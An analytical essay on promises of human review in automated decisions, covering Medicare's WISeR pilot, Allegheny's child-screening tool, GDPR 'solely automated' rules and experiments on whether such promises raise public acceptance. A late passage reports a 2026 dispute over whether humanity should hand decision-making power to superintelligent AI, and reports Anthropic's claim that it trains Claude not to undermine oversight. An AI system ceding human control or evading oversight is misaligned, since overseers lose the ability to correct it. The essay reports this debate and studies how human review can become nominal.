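# Promises of Human Review and the Public Acceptance of Automated Decisions

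## What a promise of human review claims

Governments and companies use automated decision systems, which are software that makes or recommends decisions about particular people, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or grant a benefit. Those who run or sell these systems often tell the public that people check the decisions or make them. Such a statement is a promise of human review. It may describe a working safeguard, or a process in which people sign off on decisions without the time or power to disagree.

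A current example comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, began a six-state pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Doctors in those states can request approval before performing certain procedures, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. If they do not, the claim goes through review before payment. Private technology companies handle the requests using tools that include artificial intelligence. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* promises that any recommendation against coverage will be "made by an appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine."

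To keep that promise, the companies need enough reviewer hours to decide their cases within about three days. Each clinician needs the patient's records as well as the software's output, and the time and training to assess them. The clinician also has to be free to approve a request that the software would turn down. The companies earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews, which puts some strain on that freedom. To offset this, CMS audits their decisions, cuts the pay of companies that score badly on accuracy, and pays nothing for a refusal that a patient or provider gets overturned on appeal.

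The exact wording also matters, because making a decision, reviewing it and merely being present when software makes it are different jobs. Elsewhere in the same document, CMS states that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, and that technology alone cannot issue one. A clinician who confirmed a batch of computer-drafted refusals at a glance would satisfy the rule against refusals by technology alone, but it is doubtful that the clinician would have reviewed them, and the software would have made the decisions. The physicians' association ACP, in *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025), worded the commitment differently, reporting that licensed clinicians would make the final decisions. Taken literally, that covers approvals as well, but the CMS document promises a clinician only for refusals, and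 the agency wants automatic approvals wherever possible.

### Nominal and meaningful review

In meaningful review, the reviewer has the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different decision. Nominal review exists on paper, but the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change outcomes. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning.

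Suppose two clinicians each sign a refusal of the same knee operation. One reads the patient's notes, checks them against the coverage rules and could have approved the request. The other sees only a one-line summary and a button marked "confirm". The file shows a licensed clinician's name in both cases, so neither the patient who receives the letter nor an auditor who checks only for the signature can tell which kind of review took place.

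### In the loop and on the loop

Here, "human in the loop", the usual phrase for human involvement, means that a person can influence or change the outcome of an individual case before it takes effect. This definition is close to the one in *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), which studies systems where a machine first sorts the cases and a person keeps some meaningful influence over particular ones. The influence can be procedural, such as moving a case up a queue, or it can extend to granting or denying a benefit. People who wrote the software or labelled its training data do not count, since they have no say in individual cases.

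"Human on the loop" is a looser arrangement in which the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish it from "human in the loop" by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if no decision comes out until that person acts, and on the loop if decisions come out by default but the person can stop or alter them. By this definition, a clinician who must approve a claim's refusal before the software issues it is in the loop, while one who has an hour to object before the software refuses the claim is on the loop. Common usage often puts both clinicians in the loop, since both can change the case before the refusal takes effect. Baum and Laux also count someone who reads the logs once a week as on the loop, because that person can correct how the system treats later claimants, even though the people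 in last week's log already have their decisions.

Neither position guarantees a careful look at the case. Baum and Laux describe a person who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgment. This person is in the loop by their causal test but provides no oversight. A monitor with the preparation and power to intervene may protect people better. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues would probably not count the person who only clicks "approve" as in the loop, because they require meaningful influence. A company that employs such people could therefore advertise a "human in the loop" accurately under one published definition but not under another.

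In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the phrase "in the loop" does more harm than good because it can mislead the public. They trace it to engineering, where an operator could be part of a control circuit running from sensors to motors and back. In offices, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually with no expectation that they will act. An advertiser can use the phrase in the office sense and let the public understand it in the engineering sense. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and draw on Ben Green's argument that oversight policies can legitimize flawed government algorithms. Their case rests on the history and logic of the metaphor. They propose surveys and fieldwork on what people "in the loop" do, but have not yet carried them out, so they don't establish how often the phrase misleads.

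### Statement, procedure and practice

When someone says that a human reviews the decisions, it is easy to confuse what the organization says in public, what its written procedure requires, and what its reviewers do. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes the related point in its checklist on human intervention that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and on how organizations implement it (EDPS, 2026).

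In WISeR, the public statement and the written procedure largely agree. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article by Hanson, reports that the program's rules require a human clinician to review every denial. Much less is known about what happens in practice. The best public evidence is the letters that CMS sent to four of its six contractors between January and March 2026. They became public in October through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

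The letters describe early problems. CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It told the Arizona contractor, Zyter, that no determination letters had gone out to providers or patients. It questioned the Washington State contractor, Virtix Health, about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Zyter replied that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review.

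These failures of timing and paperwork give some reason to wonder about the rest of the operation, but they do not show how long clinicians spent on each file or what share of the system's recommendations they changed, known as the override rate. The letters that Hanson describes could have come from careful clinicians in a disorganized company or from clinicians who signed whatever the software proposed. EFF suspects that the software has too much influence. It argues that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them, and that the contractors have a financial incentive to deny care. The first concern is known as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output with less independent checking than the case needs. It is a reason to ask for data on WISeR's reviewers, but it is not a substitute for that data.

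Who is at fault depends on where the gap between the promise and the actual review arises. If the public statement promises more than the written procedure provides, whoever drafted the statement has misdescribed the system. If the procedure is sound but reviewers have no time to follow it, the fault lies with staffing or management, and the official who repeats the promise may sincerely believe it.

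### Apparent and actual human involvement

The public sees the promise of human review but rarely sees the practice. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues built their analysis around this difference. Where most earlier writers had asked whether a human is in the loop, they also asked whether one appears to be, and they combined the two questions in a four-cell table.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
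|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging technology | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk delivers a refusal that the clerk has no power to change |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: hired workers transcribe receipts for an app that seems to read them by itself | Full automation: a lottery allocates a prize or a burden with no human judgment |

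In manifest humanity and full automation, people can tell correctly whether a human is involved. Traditional court judgments are an example of manifest humanity. Full automation may suit routine, low-stakes enforcement, as well as some high-stakes allocations in which nobody should judge who deserves what. In faux automation, a system appears automated but relies on hidden human workers. Users of the expenses app Expensify believed that software was reading their receipts, and were dismayed to learn in 2017 that contract workers had been reading them.

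The cell that matters most for promises of review is skeuomorphic humanity, in which a human seems to decide but does not. A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives from an older version of an object after losing its function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the idea to people. Their examples include a chatbot fluent enough to pass for a person and a clerk at a motor vehicle office who tells a driver that the insurance card must be on paper, not on a phone. Because the clerk is a person, the driver naturally supposes that a good or moving argument might help. But the clerk has no authority to make an exception, so fixed rules decide the outcome.

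A promise of human review can create the same appearance of human involvement without a clerk or a chatbot. A WISeR patient may never meet the licensed clinician and may know of one only because CMS says so. The case is one of manifest humanity if the clinician's review is meaningful, and of skeuomorphic humanity if the clinician has no real influence.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues see two main harms in this arrangement. One falls on the person who wants to contest a decision. The human presence leads that person to expect more openings for intervention than exist, and so to spend effort on someone who cannot help. The authors call this a "bait-and-switch". The harm is greater where the advertised reviewer is the only recourse. WISeR leaves the ordinary right to appeal a denied claim in place, and a doctor can ask to discuss a refusal with a reviewer when resubmitting a request. A patient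 who misjudges the first review can therefore still seek a remedy, though perhaps later and at some cost.

The other harm is to democratic debate about automation. Voters cannot decide whether they want machines to settle a given kind of case if they believe that people still settle it. They may accept automation they would have rejected, because the process looks familiar. They may also choose the wrong remedy. If people would be content with full automation, honest labelling is enough, as in laws that require chatbots to identify themselves. If people want human judgment, someone has to put a reviewer back, which costs money and works against the reason for automating.

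*Strange Loops* does not condemn every skeuomorph. A human manner can help people through a change of technology, and many patients would rather hear a grave prognosis from a person even if software produced it. But people can weigh such benefits against the deception only if they know about it, and a misleading promise keeps them from knowing. The paper makes a conceptual argument through examples and does not measure how often people misread a system or what they do as a result.

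The authors also concede that neither question has a strict yes-or-no answer. A person can have more or less discretion over a case. Observers can know that a reviewer exists but misunderstand what the reviewer does, and some know more than others. A hospital's billing staff, for instance, may understand a WISeR refusal far better than the patient does. Much nominal review falls between the cells because the reviewer could stop a decision in principle but very rarely does.

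### Trust, acceptance and perceived legitimacy

A promise of human review may change several attitudes at once, but they do not always change together. Trust is the expectation that a system, or the people behind it, will decide well enough to be relied on. Acceptance is agreement that an automated decision system is appropriate for a given task. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that people should respect its decisions, even unwelcome ones.

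*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, imagines two hospitals that use a tool called DocBot to draft treatment plans. One applies the plans automatically, while doctors at the other review them and may adapt them. A patient who trusts DocBot's accuracy might still reject the first hospital's arrangement but accept the second's because a doctor can change the plan. If the doctor actually has no authority to change it, any trust based on that authority is unwarranted.

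Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that legitimacy depends partly on visible signs of fair procedure. American judges must step aside from a case when they appear partial, because the appearance alone can damage faith in the court. Likewise, a WISeR patient could trust the clinician's medical knowledge and still deny that a company with a share in the savings has any right to decide.

A promise of human review can go through five stages: promise, effect on the public, drift, exposure and verification. An organization makes the promise, which may make people more willing to accept the system. The review can then drift from its public description, sometimes by design. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) widely expected to move people from in the loop to on the loop, and one spoke of a chance to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in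 a system grows. If nobody revises the public description, a lawsuit, leak or official inquiry may expose the difference. Verification means checking, preferably before exposure, whether the reviewers can still change a decision and whether they ever do.

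## Why governments and companies promise human review

An organization may promise human review to overcome public resistance, avoid laws that restrict automated decisions, claim an algorithm's strengths without answering for its errors, or attract customers. It may also believe that people ought to decide. A single promise can have several motives, and outsiders usually have to infer them.

### Overcoming resistance

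Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, the tool searches county records on the family, including jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care, and calculates a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, a high score meant a high risk that a judge would remove the child from home, or that someone would report the child again, within two years. A call screener sees the score and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to investigate.

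Government algorithms of this kind have met opposition. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) mentions protesters carrying signs that read "Families over Algorithms". By January 2018, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had posted a rebuttal to the writer Virginia Eubanks on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, saying that her article contained "numerous inaccuracies".

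The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) addresses the worry that caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score". It says that screening decisions "are not in any way 'dictated' by the AFST" and that supervisors have full discretion whatever the score. In another document, which Green quotes, the department expected few if any unintended harms because workers were willing to use their own discretion. The promise of human review is part of the department's case for accepting the tool. This promise is fairly specific, since it commits the county to letting a supervisor reject any score, even one the software flags as a "mandatory screen-in". The department's current web page makes a vaguer promise, that the tool is designed to "support, not replace, professional judgment".

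The first article of the European Union's AI Act gives the law's purpose as to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Beyond trustworthy AI*, a critique of the Act. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, trace the strategy of promoting uptake through trust to a 2020 White Paper in which the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The Commission's expert group had already listed human agency and oversight among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In this strategy, oversight is meant to reduce harm and so make people more willing to use the technology.

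Laux and colleagues object that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "posing acceptable risks". Suppose a developer tests a fraud-detection tool for benefits agencies, lists human oversight among the safeguards and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the proposal, the tool could then go on the market as trustworthy. But whether claimants should trust it depends on what happens over the following years, including whether the agency using it corrects errors and keeps enough reviewers. Laux and colleagues therefore argue that institutions must maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability. They also object that the developers of many high-risk systems could assess their own products, although they have a commercial interest in the result and the public may see the risks differently.

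The objection does not make the strategy cynical. Laux and colleagues accept that nobody can create trust on command, and that signalling trustworthiness is the most promising option for regulators who want people to try a new technology. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more sympathetic account of such signals. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, so they rely on substitutes such as the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules. Regulators oversee the certification behind the mark. This works only if the certification reflects what the system and its overseers do in service, and Laux and colleagues doubt that the proposal ensures this.

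### Staying outside the rules on automated decisions

Some laws give organizations a direct reason to add a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and other countries have copied the approach. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict or attach conditions to "solely" automated decisions. He argues that, as these laws are written, any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid them.

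If a lender's software refuses loans without human involvement, the lender may have to give applicants extra rights, such as a way to have a person reconsider. If the lender hires an employee to confirm each refusal, it can argue that the decisions are no longer solely automated. This argument can formally work even if the employee doesn't read the applications, and having the employee read them would cost more. The rule therefore gives the lender a reason to prefer a token reviewer to either full automation or meaningful review. Green credits this criticism to Veale and Edwards (2018), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, an analysis of draft guidance on the GDPR, and to Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*.

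Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that would be fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps its output. He examines three examples:

- **Partly self-driving cars.** Drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control from the software and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too slow for most emergencies.
- **Border searches.** Software flags passengers from airline records and social media. An EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would ignore a lead from the system.
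- **Content moderation at Facebook.** Software selects the posts for review, and low-paid contractors have a few seconds for each.

In each example, Wagner asks why a person is involved. He suggests that the driver's presence reassures the public and provides someone to hold liable after a crash. Facebook's moderators do some work that software could not yet do, but he thinks the company also includes them to suggest that humans have more agency than they do. He adds that companies could use a human in the loop to avoid the GDPR's rights to an explanation.

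The evidence is stronger for the time pressure than for the motives. Wagner infers the motives from how the systems work, not from companies' own explanations, and a reviewer may have 12 seconds because the budget is small. He shows that the incentive exists and that some arrangements fit it, but not how many companies have acted on it.

Regulators have tried to remove the incentive to use token reviewers. European data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the UK regulator's updated guidance requires a reviewer with real authority to challenge the output. A company may still find a token reviewer worthwhile if it expects nobody to check.

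The wish to avoid a ban on full automation cannot explain every promise of human review. Allegheny's supervisors were deciding which reports to investigate before the AFST existed, and Green notes that people already make the final decision in most high-stakes government uses of algorithms. Those agencies did not need to add a human reviewer to avoid such a ban.

### Praising the algorithm and disclaiming it

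The Austrian Public Employment Service used an algorithm to help decide what assistance to offer job seekers. According to research by Allhutter and colleagues (2020) that Green summarizes, the agency defended the algorithm as objective and precise. When the public raised concerns, the agency called it only a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

An agency could truthfully say both that its algorithm is precise and that a person makes the decision, just as a doctor may value a second opinion for its precision and still make the diagnosis. But the agency benefits from citing precision when someone asks why it needs the algorithm, and human review when someone asks about mistakes. Green argues that this lets agencies and vendors take credit for the benefits and leave front-line staff with the blame.

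Allegheny's FAQ similarly combines claims about the model's performance with an assurance that people remain in charge. The county reports that before the AFST, staff had screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have flagged for investigation. It puts the first version's accuracy at 70 percent, on a measure where guessing would score 50, and calls the new model "better than digital mammography in asymptomatic women". NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle* reports that county officials stress workers' power to override the tool. It also quotes the department's director, Erin Dalton, who thinks workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information".

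These claims can reasonably be reconciled, because the AFST seems to have influenced decisions while supervisors kept their discretion. The software can weigh more than 100 facts from old records faster than a screener can find them, and the screener can hear what the caller says about the family today. Independent evaluators from Stanford University found that after the AFST was introduced, the county investigated more of the children who turned out to need help, without a significant rise in its overall investigation rate.

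An agency that sincerely calls its algorithm both precise and a "second opinion" should be able to tell its staff when to rely on it and when to overrule it. If staff follow the algorithm almost every time, "second opinion" is a poor description. If they overrule it often, its precision improves outcomes only when they overrule it in the right cases. Austria's use of both descriptions is evidence that they were convenient, but it does not show how counsellors used the algorithm or prove that their review was nominal.

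### Selling the system

Vendors that sell to courts or government agencies have an obvious reason to advertise human judgment. Northpointe developed COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Green reports that the company acknowledged COMPAS can make mistakes and advised that staff "should be encouraged to use their professional judgment" and override the score where appropriate. This advice commits Northpointe to very little, because the court or agency has to provide the staff, the time and the encouragement. A vendor can give the same advice to every customer without knowing whether any of them follows it.

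Developers can have reasons other than profit for making such statements. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that developed a rival tool called the Public Safety Assessment, emphasized that judges are "not required" to follow it. Arnold Ventures also wanted courts to adopt its tool, and judges may be more willing to use a score that leaves their authority intact.

News publishers make the promise directly to their readers. Simon, in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, writes that many publishers are adopting human review and AI labels because they worry about their reputation and readers' trust. The German tabloid Express publishes articles written largely by AI under the name Klara Indernach, whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI. In a note under each article, the tabloid says its editorial team has edited and checked the text, and names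 the responsible editor.

That note commits Express to more than Northpointe's advice does Northpointe, because it says that a check has already happened and tells readers whom to ask if they find an error. The Filipino news site Rappler instead warns that its AI summaries may contain errors and refers readers to the full article, which leaves the checking to them.

Simon points out that human review conflicts with AI's main selling point, which is producing more with less work. An editor who checks every sentence of an AI article may save little time, so a publisher that wants the savings has a reason to shorten the check. Tired journalists may also approve whatever the system writes. The same conflict affects any company that sells both speed and human judgment, because a customer who wants the lowest price is also asking for less review.

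### Promises by presidents and AI executives

In late 2026, political leaders and technology executives made broader promises about human control. Few of these promises concern the review of individual cases, but much of the wording is the same.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that China's president, Xi Jinping, was already calling for AI to remain under human control when he visited the White House in September, while President Trump resisted curbs on the technology. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

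US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement. He told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

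China's wording covers all AI but doesn't specify any decision that a person must make. A government could therefore claim to control a system because it can switch it off, even if nobody checks what the system does day to day. Bessent's wording covers only military decisions and calls for involvement, which is weaker than control, since an officer who approves a computer-generated list of targets without examining it is still involved. Even the scope is uncertain, because *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an understanding about major strikes and adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Both governments have stated a principle in public, and openly abandoning it could embarrass either one. But there is no text, definition or means of inspection, so neither has accepted an obligation that the other could check.

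The executives' statements came out of a dispute between competitors. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 25 that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control".

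Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. He also accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026).

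Wang and Altman warn against a distant outcome, but their warnings do not commit Meta or OpenAI to having a person review any decision their systems make now. Amodei's statement commits him to a view about who should hold political power, but it allows a great deal of automation without case-by-case review. His distinction is also hard to apply to many of the systems in dispute. Software that refuses a disability benefit, for example, both completes a task and exercises a government's power over a citizen.

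Anthropic made a more concrete statement when it told Axios that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Researchers can test a model for that behaviour. But someone still has to oversee a model that accepts oversight, and that work is growing. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, according to a company figure reported by The Straits Times. The figure does not show how closely Anthropic's engineers read that code.

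All three executives had a commercial interest in appearing responsible. That is a reason to be cautious about their statements, but it does not show that they were insincere.

### Telling sincere promises from strategic ones

Many people who promise human review have good reasons to believe in it, because a person may notice facts that the data omit. Allegheny's call screeners worried that the AFST could not detect when a family's situation was improving, for example because the parents were receiving help. In April 2017, the county had too little data to score about 10 percent of incoming reports, so staff had to assess them without a score.

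Human review can also respect people's dignity and give them a way to appeal. Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, accepts that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. A claimant may want to explain unusual circumstances to someone who can respond, and a person with authority can correct an error before it does harm. In-Mind adds that a doctor who understands a treatment plan can explain it to the patient. But these benefits require meaningful review, and a reviewer may be unable to provide them even when people believe in them.

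An organization can promise human review sincerely and still describe it inaccurately. A company may also add reviewers only to escape a rule and then find that they catch serious errors. To judge the motive, outsiders need to know what the organization was willing to spend, disclose and change to keep the promise.

Allegheny is an unusually good example because it published figures on how often supervisors sent reports for investigation while the first version of the AFST was in use, from August 2016 to November 2018.

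| Score category | Share of reports investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" screen-in | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |
| All reports | 41% |

If supervisors had always followed the score, nearly all the reports in the top row would have led to an investigation. They overrode the "mandatory" flag in 39 percent of cases, and the county documented and reviewed those overrides. This supports the county's claim that supervisors had discretion. A high override rate does not show that they used it well, but Green cites an evaluation that found staff were able to override many of the tool's errors.

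The county also plausibly had enough screeners to keep its promise of human review. It received 15,768 reports in 2017, and a typical one took 30 to 60 minutes to process, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 hours of work in total. In April 2019 it had 23 call screener positions, which would supply about 41,000 hours a year at about 1,800 hours each. However, screeners have other duties and must cover nights and weekends, and the calculation leaves out the supervisors, who make the final decision and whose hours matter most.

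The county spent about $405,000 of the project's $1.19 million on two outside evaluations, then published the results, including unflattering ones. Half of the screeners surveyed did not express confidence in the tool's ability to assess risk. The county would have had little reason to pay for this work if it had wanted only a reassuring slogan. But the figures are for the tool's first version, so they cannot establish that the current promise is equally well supported.

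When an organization publishes less, Wagner's criteria for quasi-automation suggest what information to request. Besides the elements of meaningful review, they include the reviewer's support and legal liability. A reviewer who carries most of the legal risk but has little power over the outcome may be there mainly to take the blame.

Wagner treats very rare disagreement with the machine as a sign that the reviewer lacks agency. That is a useful warning, but a low override rate could also mean that the system is usually right. Inserting cases with known errors and checking whether reviewers catch them can help distinguish the two. An organization that runs such tests and gives reviewers more time when they miss the errors is acting as if its promise of human review matters.

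Internal documents can reveal more about motive. A company might tell the public that its reviewers study every case while budgeting only a few seconds for each. A memo proposing a reviewer solely to avoid the rules on automated decisions would be stronger evidence. A company's response to a change in the law can also reveal its motive. If a regulator stops accepting token review, a company that added reviewers only to avoid those rules has no reason to keep them in that form. It may remove them, or it may give them the time and training to do the job, which is what Wagner hopes stricter standards would lead to.

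## Does the promise make people more accepting?

People usually prefer automated systems with more human involvement, but the preference is often weak, and telling them that humans are involved sometimes has no measurable effect. The results depend heavily on what researchers told participants and what they asked them to compare.

### Testing the assurance itself

In *The importance of the assurance that 'humans are still in the decision loop'* (2021), Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo describes one of the most direct tests, an online experiment she ran on nursing-care plans made with the help of AI. Only some participants read an assurance that humans remained in the decision loop. According to Reis, Reis and Kunde's *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people trusted the combination of human and AI significantly more when assured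 that humans would keep the power to decide.

"Significantly" here means that a difference that large would rarely arise by chance if the assurance had no effect. A significant difference can still be small. Aoki also measured trust rather than acceptance.

A similar assurance had little effect in Belgium. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest described three federal projects to participants: software that spots potholes, software that predicts tax fraud, and a system that tracks crowds through their mobile phones. All participants also read that independent experts were asking questions about privacy and data security. Some then read a promise that humans "will always be involved" in AI-based decisions, and that civil servants who knew how AI works would thoroughly evaluate the program's output before anyone made a final decision. The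 promise hardly changed trust in the projects or support for them.

This text resembles what a government might publish, but parts of the scenario may have weakened its effect. The experts asked about privacy, which a reviewer does little to protect, while the promise was about preventing mistakes. The scenario also combined tax-fraud software, where a false accusation could do serious harm, with pothole detection, where few people would care whether a civil servant checks the result.

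Another explanation, from Kleizen and colleagues, is that people had largely made up their minds already. Existing attitudes, such as worry about privacy, predicted trust and support far better than anything the government said about the projects. One participant wrote about losing benefits because a computer switched a date between parent and child. A paragraph about well-trained civil servants is unlikely to persuade someone with that experience.

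The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a similarly weak effect for welfare decisions. Researchers told some participants that people could appeal the AI's decisions to human administrators. This raised trust slightly but did little to change their basic view of using AI for welfare. Participants' acceptance was closely linked to their trust in government institutions.

That link may help explain why an assurance works in some places and not in others, since people have to believe the government that gives it. For *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*, researchers in Norway showed 20 people a prototype of an AI-enabled welfare service and interviewed them about it. The participants were generally positive, which the researchers attributed partly to the reassurance of having humans in the loop, but also to high trust in government and openness about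 the data and the model's logic. Twenty interviews can show that people mention human involvement as a reason for comfort, but not how much it matters apart from the other reasons.

### Choosing between systems

Researchers can also measure how much people value human involvement by making them weigh it against other things they want. In a conjoint experiment, participants see two options that differ in several features and choose the one they prefer. Because a computer sets the features at random, researchers can calculate from thousands of choices how much each feature changes an option's chance of being chosen, averaged over all the other features.

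Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 members of a UK online panel in December 2019. They preregistered their hypotheses and design. Each participant compared five pairs of AI-assisted systems for granting work visas, then five pairs for residents' parking permits. For the parking permits, a randomly chosen half read that the local government had little discretion because permits depended on location. The other half read that it had a lot of discretion because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities.

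The systems differed in accuracy, cost, openness about the algorithm and whether applicants could appeal. Visa systems also differed in who developed the algorithm, and parking systems in whether the government kept and shared personal data. Human involvement had four levels. At the lowest, an administrator processed the application "with 100% of the decision made by the computer algorithm", and at the others the algorithm made 75, 50 or 25 percent of the decision.

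Even at the lowest level, an administrator handles the file but decides nothing, which is close to nominal review. The experiment therefore measures how much people value additional human influence when a human is already present, but not how they would react to a system with no staff. The percentages are also ambiguous, because a participant could take "25 percent of the decision" to mean a quarter of the cases or a quarter of the weight in each case.

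The table gives the change in a system's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, when one feature improves.

| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants can appeal | +9 | +11 | +12 |
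| Each application costs £10 instead of £1,000 (visa) or £100 (parking) | +20 | +18 | +18 |

The 4 points for visas are a difference in how often participants chose a system. They had to pick one system from each pair, so the average system was chosen 50 percent of the time. Systems in which the administrator decided nothing were chosen about 48 percent of the time, and systems in which the administrator made three-quarters of the decision about 52 percent. The same calculation for accuracy gives about 41 percent for systems that were right 80 percent of the time and 59 percent for those that were right 99 percent of the time.

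Horvath and colleagues measured which system people prefer, not whether they accept AI for the service. Every system used AI, and participants had to choose one of two even if they objected to both. Someone who thinks that no computer should decide on visas can still prefer the system with more human input. The 4 points therefore do not mean that human involvement would win over 4 percent of the public.

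More human involvement increased acceptance in two of the three scenarios, though the evidence is much firmer for visas than for parking. The 3-point effect for parking permits with little discretion was significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5. When officials had a lot of discretion over permits, participants liked a 25 percent human share best, by 4 points over none, but this was also significant only at the 10 percent level. A 75 percent share scored almost no higher than none. Participants may have feared favouritism if a local official judged who was needy enough for a permit, but the experiment did not ask for their reasons.

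Participants also rated each system's fairness on a seven-point scale. The highest level of human involvement had a small effect on these ratings for visas, about half the size of its effect on choices. It had no detectable effect on the ratings for either kind of parking permit. Accuracy and the right to appeal raised the ratings in all three scenarios.

Horvath and colleagues found little evidence that human review makes people more forgiving of an inaccurate or expensive system. They had expected bad features to do less damage when the human share of the decision was higher, but only one of the 66 combinations they estimated was significant at the 5 percent level. For parking permits with little discretion, a £100 cost did about 7 points less damage if the administrator made 75 percent of the decision. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce about three significant results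 in 66 estimates.

Human involvement mattered more to some participants than the average suggests. Those who preferred dealing with an official in person or by phone to using an app chose visa systems with no human share 47 percent of the time, and systems with a 75 percent human share 54 percent of the time. Keen app users showed no such preference for human involvement. How much participants knew about AI made no significant difference.

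The comparison with appeals is less straightforward than the table suggests, because many participants probably imagined a person hearing the appeal, although the description said only that an appeal was possible. If so, part of the 9 to 12 points for appeals also reflects a preference for human judgment, but after the decision and at the applicant's request. The British and Belgian results on human involvement then look more alike, because people in neither country attached much value to a civil servant's routine work on the file.

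German respondents put similar weight on performance. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* reports two conjoint studies with more than 3,000 participants, on algorithms that predict burglaries and skin cancer. Participants were willing to give up openness about the algorithm, and the involvement of citizens and others in its design, for small gains in effectiveness, defined as the share of actual burglaries or cancers the algorithm would catch. The studies did not test human review of individual cases, but they suggest that the British participants' emphasis on accuracy was not limited to permits, since it also appears when safety and health are at stake.

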